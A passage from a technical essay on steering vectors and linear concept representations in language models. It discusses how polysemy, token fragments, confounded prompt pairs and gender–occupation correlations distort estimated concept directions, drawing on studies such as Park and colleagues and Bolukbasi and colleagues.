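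When a word's token also begins longer words, that use acts like another sense. In a text about volcanoes, a model has to give "bas" a high score where "basalt" is likely to come next, so γ("bas") needs a component for English geology as well as one for French. Since most of LLaMA-2's training text is English, these fragment uses will tend to pull French words towards English contexts, so their effect on English⇒French is probably not just random noise. If the pull were the same for every word, it would only shorten the difference vectors, but "bas" also picks up components for rocks and herbs (from "basalt" and "basil"), while "est" picks up components for rivers and hormones (from "estuary" and "estrogen").

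Fragments also make the output harder to interpret. For the prompt "The prince matured and eventually became the", Park and colleagues added the male⇒female vector at increasing strengths. At half the maximum strength, the most likely token was "em", ahead of "king" and "queen". They explain "em" as the start of words like "emperor", but it could equally be the start of "empress". If so, a later token would determine the gender.

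Dropping words with several tokens also leaves few words to choose from. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that for most language models, fewer than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet are single tokens. Those entries cover many languages and include multi-word expressions, so the share of everyday English words that are single tokens must be higher.

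### How much of the word form remains in context?

The words that pass this filter tend to be short and common. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, cite an estimate that over 80% of frequent English words have more than one meaning. They examined such words inside a model, which gives each occurrence its own vector. If the model fully separated the meanings, the vectors for two uses of "bank" with different meanings should be no more alike than those for two unrelated words.

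The researchers took 407 nouns and verbs from text in which people had labelled each word's sense. For each word, they compared four kinds of sentence pairs: the same word in the same sense, the same word in different senses, two synonyms, and two unrelated words. They recorded the activations of the neurons in each feed-forward layer at the word's position and compared them using cosine similarity. The nine models had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, but all are from 2023 or earlier.

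In every model, one word used in two senses gave more similar activations than two synonyms did. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the difference between the same word in the same sense and unrelated words. A ratio above zero means that sharing a word form makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does.

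| Model | Ratio in the first layer | Lowest ratio in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The influence of the word form falls with depth but doesn't disappear. Some of it may be unavoidable in models that process text from left to right. In "The bank was steep", such a model has processed only "The bank" when it computes the vector for "bank", so the vector can't reflect which kind of bank is meant. BERT also uses the words that follow, and its ratio reaches the lowest value in the table.

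Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at sparse autoencoders, whose features are each meant to represent one concept. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. For GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features gave nearly the same result.

Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these features encode the word form, but a feature for nouns would also respond equally to both kinds of bank, because both are nouns. Their main example is a feature that fires for 232 different ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly identify any particular word. The 18% to 36% is better read as an upper limit on the features that encode word form.

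They also report that word form is easy to remove. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average for the word, then found the main directions among the differences. Removing 20 of these directions lowered the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2, and removing 50 pushed it below zero. These results conflict with the paper's statement that removal made uses of the same word slightly more similar and synonyms less similar, which would widen the gap between them instead of closing it.

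### Separate senses and longer words

The simplest precaution is to choose pairs in which each word has one dominant meaning, or in which both words have the same other meanings in similar proportions. A researcher could first estimate these proportions from text with labelled senses. The list of gender pairs for LLaMA-2 is short, though, so the researcher can't be very selective.

Another option is to use vectors computed in context. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that a transformer starts from one stored vector per token, then computes a new one for each occurrence. Using "king" and "queen" only in sentences about monarchs should bring both ruler weights closer to one, though Ait Hou and Hwa's results suggest that some of the word form will remain in the vectors. This doesn't fix the unembedding vectors, which stay the same in every context and still determine the odds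 of the next word.

A model could also learn a separate vector for each sense. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (2015) does this with word2vec-style vectors. For each occurrence of a word, the method averages the vectors of the surrounding words, assigns the occurrence to the best-fitting cluster of contexts, and updates only the vector for that sense. *sense2vec* (2015) argues that vectors combining several senses harm classifiers and that separate vectors help. *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?* (2015) is more sceptical, and finds that adding dimensions to the vectors is the most straightforward way to get better results.

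*PolyLM* (2021) applies the idea to a language model and makes a word's probability the sum of its senses' probabilities. The measurement theorem would then apply to senses, so the log-odds between the ruler senses of "queen" and "king" would be linear in the context embedding, but the log-odds between the words themselves generally would not. Using this approach with an existing model would also require retraining it.

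Arora and colleagues recover senses without retraining by expressing each word vector as a combination of at most five out of about 2,000 topic vectors. For "tie", these correspond to clothing, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. They note that 2,000 topics are too coarse to represent individual senses. This would be a serious problem for a gender pair, because "king" and "queen" would probably share a single royalty topic, so subtracting one from the other would leave nothing.

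For words with several tokens, Valois and colleagues propose representing a word as a frame, the ordered list of its tokens' unembedding vectors. The order matters because in Gemma 2, "ad" and "mit" form "admit", while "mit" and "ad" form the Spanish "mitad" ("half"), so averaging the two vectors would give both words the same representation. They define a concept as the frame closest to the frames of all the words WordNet lists for it, and the difference between two concept frames serves as a concept direction.

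This makes "princess" usable again, but the noise from fragments remains, because "cess" has the same vector in every word where it appears. The method also compares frames position by position. If "prince" is a single token, it matches "prince" with "prin" and leaves "cess", which carries the gender, without a counterpart.

The evidence for frames is limited too. Valois and colleagues found that in over 99% of words the token vectors are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), but one would expect this of almost any three or four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. They also found that words project positively onto the frames of their own concepts while random frames don't, but the concept frames are built from those same words.

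They then used frames to guide text generation in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3. At each step, the method picks the candidate token that best matches a chosen concept, such as woman minus man. The match improved as the number of candidates grew. Since the method selects tokens for this match, the improvement doesn't show that the frame isolates gender.

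## Do pairs of sentences isolate a concept better than pairs of words?

Pairs of sentences don't isolate a concept better by themselves, though they solve two problems with pairs of words. First, some concepts, such as truth, have no word pair. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* points out that "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false. Swapping "flat" for "round" would make this sentence true, but the same swap makes "A pancake is flat" false. Second, a sentence settles which meaning of a word applies. In "She is the monarch of England", "monarch" can't mean a butterfly. But a sentence also has more parts that can change along with the concept, and the people or language models that write the prompts often fail to keep them all fixed.

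### The ideal pair of contexts

Park and colleagues define steering vectors with pairs of contexts that ideally differ only in the target concept (section 2). If W is male⇒female, and λ₀ and λ₁ are the embeddings of "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", the formal conditions for every separable concept Z are

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀)

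The first condition makes a female next word more likely after "She". It uses probabilities, but for a binary concept the odds rise whenever the probability does. The second is easier to read after replacing P(W, Z) with P(W) · P(Z | W), which reduces it to

P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀)

If Z is language, French must be as common among female words after "She" as after "He", and likewise among male words. Here is an invented pair that passes for these two concepts:

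| | king | roi | queen | reine | French words in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after λ₀ | 72% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| after λ₁ | 18% | 2% | 40% | 40% | 42% |

In both contexts, 10% of the male words and 50% of the female words are French. The overall share of French still more than doubles, because female words are more often French and there are now more of them. Park and colleagues describe such pairs in prose as having the same distribution on all off-target concepts, which is a stricter condition than their formula. The description and the formula agree when gender and language are independent among the four words, as they are if both concepts have a direction (section 2).

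The second condition covers every separable concept, including those that nobody has thought of. For instance, the prompt "She is the monarch of England," may make mentions of Elizabeth's and Victoria's reigns more likely, which would also change the likely century. Prompt pairs that meet the condition are hard to find, so Park and colleagues build their steering vectors from word pairs instead.

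Researchers can still partly check prompt pairs. The proof in section 2 shows that the difference λ₁ − λ₀ must have a zero dot product with the concept direction of every separable Z, so a researcher with a list of known directions could test each pair against them. This check works only at the model's last layer and only for concepts that have word pairs.

### Minimal pairs from a template

In practice, researchers write pairs of prompts that look minimally different and average over many pairs. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used 100 pairs per concept. The researchers had a language model list varied subjects, then put them into a fixed template to get pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They averaged the differences between the paired prompts' activations at the last token.

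The last token is the word that names the concept, so these pairs are close to being word pairs. Varying the subject averages out anything that depends on the subject. But if every pair ends in the same two words, all other differences between "happy" and "sad" stay in the average, including frequency and unrelated meanings, and 100 pairs remove these confounds no better than one pair would.

There is some evidence that the vectors represent more than the wording of the sentences. Zeng and colleagues computed vectors from text and added them to models that generate both text and images while the models were producing an image. In the model where transfer worked best, the text vectors had on average 84% of the effect of vectors computed from images. The spelling or frequency of "happy" could hardly make a picture look happier, so part of the vector must represent the emotion. The vectors may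 still represent other things too. For example, a vector from formal and colloquial sentences also led to pictures with more formal clothes and rooms. That could be a confound, or the model could have one broad concept of formality.

### An age direction that changes gender

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, give an example of paired prompts that differ in more than the intended concept. They steer image generators by adding a vector to the output of the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into vectors. Their example of a bad pair for age is "A shot of a young woman" and "A shot of a old man". A direction from prompts like these made people in the images older and also changed their gender. The evidence is a row of example images, without a success rate.

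The size of this confound depends only on the share of men in each group. Let g be the difference between "man" and "woman" in the encoder's output. Suppose every prompt describes either a man or a woman, and men appear in a share p of the "old" prompts and a share q of the "young" ones. The mean difference then contains (p − q)g, however the prompts are paired. If men appear in 90% of the old prompts and 30% of the young ones, this term is 0.6g. Balancing the prompts makes p equal to q, which removes the term.

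Ekin and Gandelsman ask the language model that writes their prompts for balanced pairs, such as "A shot of a young person" and "A shot of a old person". They also average only the vectors at the words "young" and "old". In their example images, the resulting direction changes age with much less effect on gender.

Averaging over the concept words removes differences stored at other words, such as those describing the background. Whether it would remove gender from the original, unbalanced prompts depends on the encoder. The vector for "old" in "old man" can't contain anything about "man" if the encoder processes text from left to right, but it can if the encoder uses the whole sentence at once. Balancing the prompts corrects the gender imbalance in either case, but someone had to notice it first. Balancing also equalises only what the prompts state, so the encoder may still associate "old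 person" with men more than it does "young person".

### A logic vector that captured the answer

Balance is harder to achieve when the confound is the model's own answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied models that judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The right answer is "entailment" for "Alice is a friend of Bob" followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "contradiction" for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to herself". The paper's main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, identified none of 4,957 contradictions.

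To repair it, they subtracted the model's average activation on items it got wrong from its average on items it got right, and added the result at layer 13 of 16. They intended the difference to capture good versus bad reasoning. But the model almost always answered "entailment", so the items it got right were entailments and the items it got wrong were contradictions. The two groups therefore also differed in item type and correct label.

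When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on contradiction items, the model's accuracy rose to 100%. But adding it on 500 entailment items lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. Testing the vector on unrelated tasks, such as trivia, would not have revealed this drop, because those tasks don't use the same labels.

Two further tests suggest that the vector acts on the label. On three other reasoning benchmarks, raising the score of the "contradiction" token without any steering vector gave the same accuracy as using the vector. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, adding the vector only at the final answer produced the full repair, while adding it only during the reasoning produced none.

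Other parts of the study are less clear. The printed formula gives a vector from contradiction items to entailment items, which should push answers towards "entailment", but it pushed them the other way. Yuan and Vlachos also write that no steering strength restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but one of their tables lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1. If the table is right, the damage appeared only at stronger settings, such as the 1.5 they chose. A vector computed from randomly shuffled success and failure labels also flipped the answers. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the confound, but shuffling should make the two groups alike, so the difference between their means should be little more than noise.

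Yuan and Vlachos suggest three ways to avoid the confound. The first is to balance both groups by label, which is impossible here because the model never classified a contradiction correctly. The second is to remove the components along the unembedding vectors of the label tokens, but this would leave any trace of the label elsewhere in the vector. The third is to swap the labels in the templates, so that neither answer always goes with the same kind of item. This should cancel a preference for a particular word, but it requires a model that can follow the swapped labels.

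### Suppressing what other classes share

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses activations from several concepts, such as a set of emotions, and treats those from every concept except the target as a sample of irrelevant variation, so nobody has to name the confound.

They first average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre. The starting vector δ is the target's average minus this centre. For each concept c they also compute a scatter matrix S_c, which records how far its activations lie from the centre in every direction. They then form

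A = S_target − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

where r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other concepts. The k leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target's scatter most exceeds this penalty. The steering vector is the projection of δ onto the space that they span.

For example, in two dimensions, let the first coordinate be the target concept and the second the topic of the text. Suppose the target's activations all lie at (1, 1), so δ has equal amounts of concept and topic and a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. The target's scatter matrix then has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the other concepts vary only in topic, with an average squared distance of 4 from the centre. With r = 1, the rows of A are (1, 1) and (1, −3), and its leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24). Keeping only δ's component along this eigenvector raises its cosine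 with the concept to 0.97.

If the other concepts don't vary in topic at all, A is just the target's own scatter, its leading eigenvector is (1, 1), and the method removes none of the confound. The method can remove topic, style or length only if they also vary among the other concepts. It can't distinguish the target from a confound that occurs only with the target, and the answer label in the logic example could easily be such a confound.

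Xenos and colleagues tested the method with a confound that they planted themselves. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for the concept, relevance and fluency, and sorted the instructions into five topics. In one dataset the topics had their natural proportions, while in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic:

| Vector from the skewed data | Cosine with the planted topic | AxBench score (0 to 2) |
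|---|---|---|
| target's average minus the centre | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| the same, after the projection | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| the same, with the known topic direction removed | not reported | 0.583 |

Without the projection, the skewed topics lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306. The projection recovered most of the loss without using any topic labels. This is good evidence that the projection helps with a confound that varies widely among the other concepts, which is the favourable case.

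The projection can also remove part of the target. If the target is joy and the other concepts include several pleasant emotions, whatever they have in common counts as irrelevant. In a separate test, scores rose as Xenos and colleagues added other concepts, peaked at 20 concepts and declined at 50. They suggest that a large pool brings in noise or correlated concepts.

### Splitting a vector into parts

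Another approach is to keep the confounded vector and decompose it afterwards. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) start with two collections of text, such as answers to medical research questions and answers to general instructions. They record an activation for every token, match each one from the medical text with the most similar one from the general text, and subtract. The matching is meant to cancel the token's own contribution, so that the difference reflects its context.

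They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about four of them active for any one difference, and no constant term, so it approximates each difference as a positively weighted sum of a few features. To interpret a feature, the researchers steer the model with it and have a language model describe how the output changes. Other language models then discard features that are irrelevant, unclear or duplicated.

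In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the medical vector split into four parts: cell signalling and gene regulation, treatments and procedures, diseases and complications, and a tendency to frame any topic in terms of research studies. The last part is a confound if the aim was to find a direction for medicine. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the parts was frequent use of the word "patients".

To measure whether the parts are purer than the whole, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered 128 responses with each vector and had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each response. They then computed how similar the names were to one another:

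| Model and layer | Mean difference | Average of the parts | Range of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.261 to 0.381 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.248 to 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.434 to 0.476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.230 to 0.622 |

The parts had more consistent effects than the mean difference in all four cases. On a second dataset, the mean difference did better in one of four cases, apparently because it already represented a single narrow topic. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the unclear parts accounts for some of the improvement. The scores also measure how narrow an effect is, so an effect can score well and still be the wrong one.

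Splitting the differences can separate the concept from a confound that occurs in only some of them. If every difference contains the concept and the confound in the same proportion, the autoencoder can represent both with one feature, and training does not push it to separate them. For example, if every pair goes from a young woman to an old man, age and gender would probably end up in the same feature. A person or a language model also has to select the features that belong to the concept.

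### Maximum likelihood without word pairs

The sum of scaled prompt differences from *Toward a Flexible Framework* (section 4) is a maximum-likelihood estimate. The method defines a concept as a unit vector in an idealised space and treats the scaled differences l₁, …, lₙ as samples from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

f(l) = c(κ) · exp(κ μ·l)

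Here μ is the concept direction, κ says how tightly the differences cluster around it, and c(κ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The logarithm of the likelihood of all n differences is n log c(κ) + κ μ·(l₁ + … + lₙ). Among unit vectors μ, this is largest when μ points the same way as the sum, so the estimate is

μ̂ = (l₁ + … + lₙ) / ‖l₁ + … + lₙ‖

The scaling matters when a few pairs are unusual. Suppose two differences are (1, 0) and a third is (0, 10), perhaps because one of its prompts is in a different format. The ordinary mean is 79 degrees away from the first two, while the estimate from scaled differences is 27 degrees away. But scaling also gives a pair whose difference is tiny and mostly noise as much weight as any other.

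The method can also measure lengths using the covariance of the unembedding vectors, as Park and colleagues do. Once converted back to the model's own space, the result differs only in how much weight each pair gets. Either way, the estimate is a weighted sum of the original difference vectors, so it keeps any confound that all the pairs share.

### Rewriting a text twice

A researcher can also create a pair by having a language model change one thing in an existing text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) did this in *RATE* to estimate how much a single attribute, such as positive sentiment, affects the output of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative texts has the same weakness as a mean difference from unmatched groups, because the texts may differ in other ways.

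Rewriting also introduces confounds. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only the target attribute, but it also corrected typos. They therefore have the model rewrite its output to restore the original attribute, and they compare the two rewrites, which both have the typos corrected, instead of using the original text.

They tested this on film reviews with an attribute that should have no effect on the score, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of their examples went as follows:

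| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, which is zero. Over the whole collection, the error from single rewrites grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

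The proof by Reber and colleagues assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the attribute, so that a typo lowers the score by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one. Reber and colleagues applied the method to scores, but subtracting the activations of the two rewrites would also remove the effects of corrected typos, tidier formatting and similar changes from the difference vector, if each side effect added the same vector to both rewrites.

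Some side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. In one example, a reviewer gives a film a 2 instead of a 1 and calls it the worst movie. The positive rewrite calls it the best movie but keeps the rating of 2, so the review no longer makes sense. Rewriting it as negative makes it coherent again, so the two rewrites differ in coherence as well as sentiment. Starting with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews should cancel this effect, because the incoherent version would be positive half the time and negative the other half. But if the rewriter always makes the positive version longer, regardless of the original's sentiment, the average difference will still include length.

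Zeng and colleagues use a related method to make pairs of images. They generate a neutral picture and have an editing model make the person happier in one copy and sadder in the other. Both images have been edited once, so any traces the editor leaves in every picture cancel out. The researchers inspected all the pairs and redid the failed edits, which were fewer than 5%. A changed background is easier to spot this way than a slight side effect in every pair, such as happier faces that also look a little younger.

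## What happens when separable concepts are correlated in text, as gender and occupation are?

When two separable concepts are correlated in text, a direction computed for one can include part of the other. Most nurses are women and most engineers are men, so a sample of texts about women will contain more nurses than a sample about men. Researchers can correct this by choosing the sample carefully, but the model itself learned from correlated text.

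### Separable but not independent

Causal separability depends on which combinations exist, while statistical independence depends on how often they occur. Take an invented sample of 200 people:

| | Nurse | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| **women** | 90 | 10 |
| **men** | 10 | 90 |

Gender and occupation are separable because every combination of the two occurs, and a text can describe a male nurse or a female engineer without contradiction. But they aren't independent, because learning that someone is a nurse raises the probability that the person is a woman from 50% to 90%.

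Frequencies in text can differ from those in the world. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", since people often leave common assumptions unsaid. Counting such phrases would suggest that nurses are mostly men. But in word2vec, "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male", presumably because training also used less direct evidence from surrounding words.

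### The gender direction in a sample of nurses and engineers

Suppose that a model represents each person in the sample by the vector m + Wg + Zo. Here W is 1 for women and 0 for men, Z is 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, g is the gender vector and o is the occupation vector. The average for women is m + g + 0.9o and the average for men is m + 0.1o, so the difference of group means is

g + 0.8o

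If g and o are perpendicular and equally long, the estimated gender direction has a cosine of 0.78 with g, or an angle of 39 degrees. The estimated occupation direction has the same problem, because 90% of the nurses and 10% of the engineers are women, so the average for nurses minus the average for engineers is o + 0.8g. The cosine between the two estimates is 1.6/1.64, or about 0.98, even though the true directions are perpendicular. Someone comparing the estimates could easily conclude that the model barely distinguishes gender from occupation, when the overlap comes entirely from the sample.

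Matching on occupation removes the extra term. The representation of a female nurse minus that of a male nurse is (m + g + o) − (m + o) = g, and the same holds for engineers. The researcher only needs to subtract the male average from the female average within each occupation and then average the two differences. But other correlated concepts, such as age, stay in the direction unless the researcher matches on them too.

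*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steers models to test how gender affects their decisions. It computes the gender vector from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes and traits. Gender and stereotypes are deliberately correlated in these sentences, so the vector probably represents both. If steering with it changes a decision, either could be the reason.

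Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for words whose grammatical gender is less correlated with the gender of a person. Occupation words can't separate the two, because a word like the Spanish "actriz" is grammatically feminine and also refers to a woman. Inanimate nouns can separate them at least in part, so Xiao and Li took about 6,000 in each of Spanish and French, half of them masculine, and put each noun into ten templates whose content stayed nearly constant. They also collected sentences from Wikipedia for comparison.

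The templates gave a purer direction than the Wikipedia sentences, and the difference of group means did better than two kinds of classifier. A method scored higher if it removed grammatical gender from inanimate nouns while preserving the difference between words like "actor" and "actriz". The models were older encoders such as multilingual BERT. Templates also hold only the context constant. Xiao and Li note that Spanish writers often associate "luna" ("moon", feminine) with emotionality and softness, and the vector for "luna" can keep this association in any template.

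### Can word pairs avoid the correlation?

The difference d = γ(she) − γ(he) could contain a component for occupation, even though neither word implies one, because a model learns both vectors from text in which "she" follows mentions of nurses more often than "he" does. Park and colleagues suggest that a direction from word pairs might be an ideal probe (section 1) because words like "he" and "she" seem perfectly matched on occupation.

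A good model should prefer "she" after "The nurse said that", and this preference doesn't show that the gender direction d contains occupation. The log-odds of "she" against "he" are λ(x)·d, so the correlation could come from the context embedding λ(x) or from d. In two invented models, A and B, the first entry of a context embedding represents gender and the second represents occupation, with 1 for a nurse and −1 for an engineer. Model A has d = (2, 0), which contains only gender, while model B has d = (2, 1), which also contains occupation. The percentages assume that the next word is "she" or "he".

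| Context | λ(x) in A | "she" in A | λ(x) in B | "she" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | (0.5, 1) | 73% | (0, 1) | 73% |
| The engineer said that | (−0.5, −1) | 27% | (0, −1) | 27% |
| My brother is a nurse, and | (−2, 1) | 1.8% | (−2, 1) | 4.7% |
| My brother is an engineer, and | (−2, −1) | 1.8% | (−2, −1) | 0.7% |

The two models make the same predictions when the text leaves gender open, but they differ when the text specifies it. In A, the context embedding already encodes a likely gender for the nurse, and "brother" overrides it. In B, even after "brother", the odds of "she" are about 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an engineer.

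Running these prompts on a real model would provide useful but inconclusive evidence. The output depends only on the product λ(x)·d, so a clean d could still produce B's numbers if the context embedding gives some weight to "nurse" despite "brother".

A gender direction can leave occupation unchanged even when the model's predictions reflect the correlation between the two, but the context embeddings must then encode that correlation. By the intervention theorem in section 2, moving a context along the steering vector for gender does not change the log-odds of concepts separable from gender, such as occupation. Yet a good model should make "nurse" more likely after "She works as a" than after "He works as a", so the embeddings of these two contexts must differ in occupation as well as gender.

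### Words drawn evenly from the vocabulary

The estimate of the causal inner product in section 2 assumes that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent, where λ̄_W and λ̄_Z are the steering vectors for two separable concepts. Their proof only requires the two numbers to be uncorrelated. Under this assumption, knowing that a random word is French helps little in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman.

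According to a footnote, this concerns words drawn from the vocabulary, and separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text. Each word counts once, so how often "she" and "nurse" occur together matters only through its effect on the word vectors.

Park and colleagues checked the assumption for two pairs of concepts, using all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary. The numbers were uncorrelated for male⇒female and English⇒French, which are separable, but correlated for adding "-s" and adding "-ing" to verbs, which are not separable.

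This check adds no evidence beyond the angles in section 2. The steering vectors were λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_W and λ̄_Z = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z, so

Cov(λ̄_W·γ, λ̄_Z·γ) = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

= γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

The last line is the causal inner product of the two concept directions. When both directions have length one, it is also the correlation between the two numbers. The plots therefore had to show no correlation wherever the directions were at right angles. Also, neither pair of concepts resembles gender and occupation.

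A correlation among occupation words could also nearly disappear in an average over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that 1% of the tokens are occupation words with an occupation value of 1 or −1, and all other tokens have a value of 0. Suppose also that the gender value has a variance of 1 in both groups and a correlation of 0.8 with occupation among the occupation words. Over the whole vocabulary, the covariance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and the standard deviation of the occupation value is 0.1, so the correlation is only 0.08. The corresponding angle is 85 degrees, which is close to a right angle despite the correlation of 0.8 among the occupation words.

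### Occupations along the gender direction in word2vec

The best-known measurements of gender and occupation come from word2vec and are now dated. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. They computed the difference vectors for ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and used the first principal component of those differences as the gender direction. They acknowledged that the differences weren't parallel, partly because different pairs come with different biases.

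In word vectors trained on newspaper text, the occupations that projected furthest toward "she" on the difference between "she" and "he" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest toward "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with stereotype ratings by US crowd workers. Their rank correlation with projections in GloVe vectors trained on different text was 0.81, so the pattern was not specific to one newspaper collection or one algorithm.

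Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine between the occupation's vector and the gender direction averaged 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this substantial, but random vectors with 300 entries would average about 0.05. The agreement with human ratings is therefore better evidence of a stereotype than the size of the cosines.

Another test compared individual pairs. Crowd workers suggested 100 words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 that are only stereotypically gendered, such as "sewing". Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether each word was closer to the right member of a pair:

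| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |

The difference vector between "she" and "he" sorted words gendered by stereotype almost as well as words gendered by definition, while the one between "Mary" and "John" sorted stereotyped words better than definitional ones. This suggests that some difference vectors contain more stereotype than others. But as in the two-model example, we can't tell from the results alone how much of the association lies in "she" and how much in "sewing".

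Bolukbasi and colleagues also asked how much of the similarity between two other words comes from gender. Let w and v be word vectors of length one, and let w⊥ and v⊥ be what remains after removing their components along the gender direction. The share due to gender is

β(w, v) = [w·v − w⊥·v⊥ / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w·v)

β, the share of two words' similarity attributed to gender, was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" and −1% for "pitcher" and "softball". The formula assumes that the gender direction contains only gender. If the direction also contains occupation or leisure interests, β will include some similarity that comes from those instead.

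### The same measurement in newer models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They used nine of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten pairs, omitting "Mary" and "John" because they wanted to study first names. For each word, they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and made 3,000 more by swapping in its partner. "She" and "he" therefore appeared in the same sentences, including any about nurses, which removes the correlation from the sample.

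For each word, they averaged the vectors that the model computed in these sentences, then took the first principal component of the differences. A classifier that used only a name's projection onto this direction predicted the name's gender about as well as one that used the whole vector. In Llama, the accuracies were 75.2% with the projection and 75.5% with the whole vector. Mistral was an exception, with 67.8% and 74.0%.

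An and colleagues then inserted 470 names and 28 occupations into a template that gives a person's occupation and asks whether the person is male or female. The name appears both before and after the occupation. In all four models, the second occurrence of the name was further towards the female side for female-dominated occupations, such as nursing, and further towards the male side for male-dominated ones. The probability of the answer "female" shifted in the same way.

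As in the two-model example, this shift could occur because the model infers a nurse's likely gender or because the direction partly measures nursing. If the direction partly measures nursing, the occupation should shift the projection equally for all names, whereas an inference about gender should have less effect when the name is clearly male or female. An and colleagues report smaller effects for such names, except in OLMo, but they mainly compare probabilities. Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a probability of 50% to 73% but a probability of 99% only to 99.6%, so smaller shifts in probability would be expected for these names even if the log-odds shifted equally for every name. Comparing the projections themselves would be a better test.

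Gender also affects which occupation a model predicts. An and colleagues put each of the 470 names into the same biographies, with other signs of gender removed, and had the models predict the occupation. Llama correctly predicted "dietitian" more often when the name was feminine and "pastor" more often when it was masculine.

For each occupation, they compared this bias with the correlation between a name's gender projection and the probability of the right answer. Across the 28 occupations, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. The projection-based measure didn't reveal the bias for "nurse" and "journalist", and it indicated a bias for "physician" and "accountant" that was absent from the predictions. The gender direction is only a rough guide to how a model links gender with occupation.

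### What remains after the direction is removed

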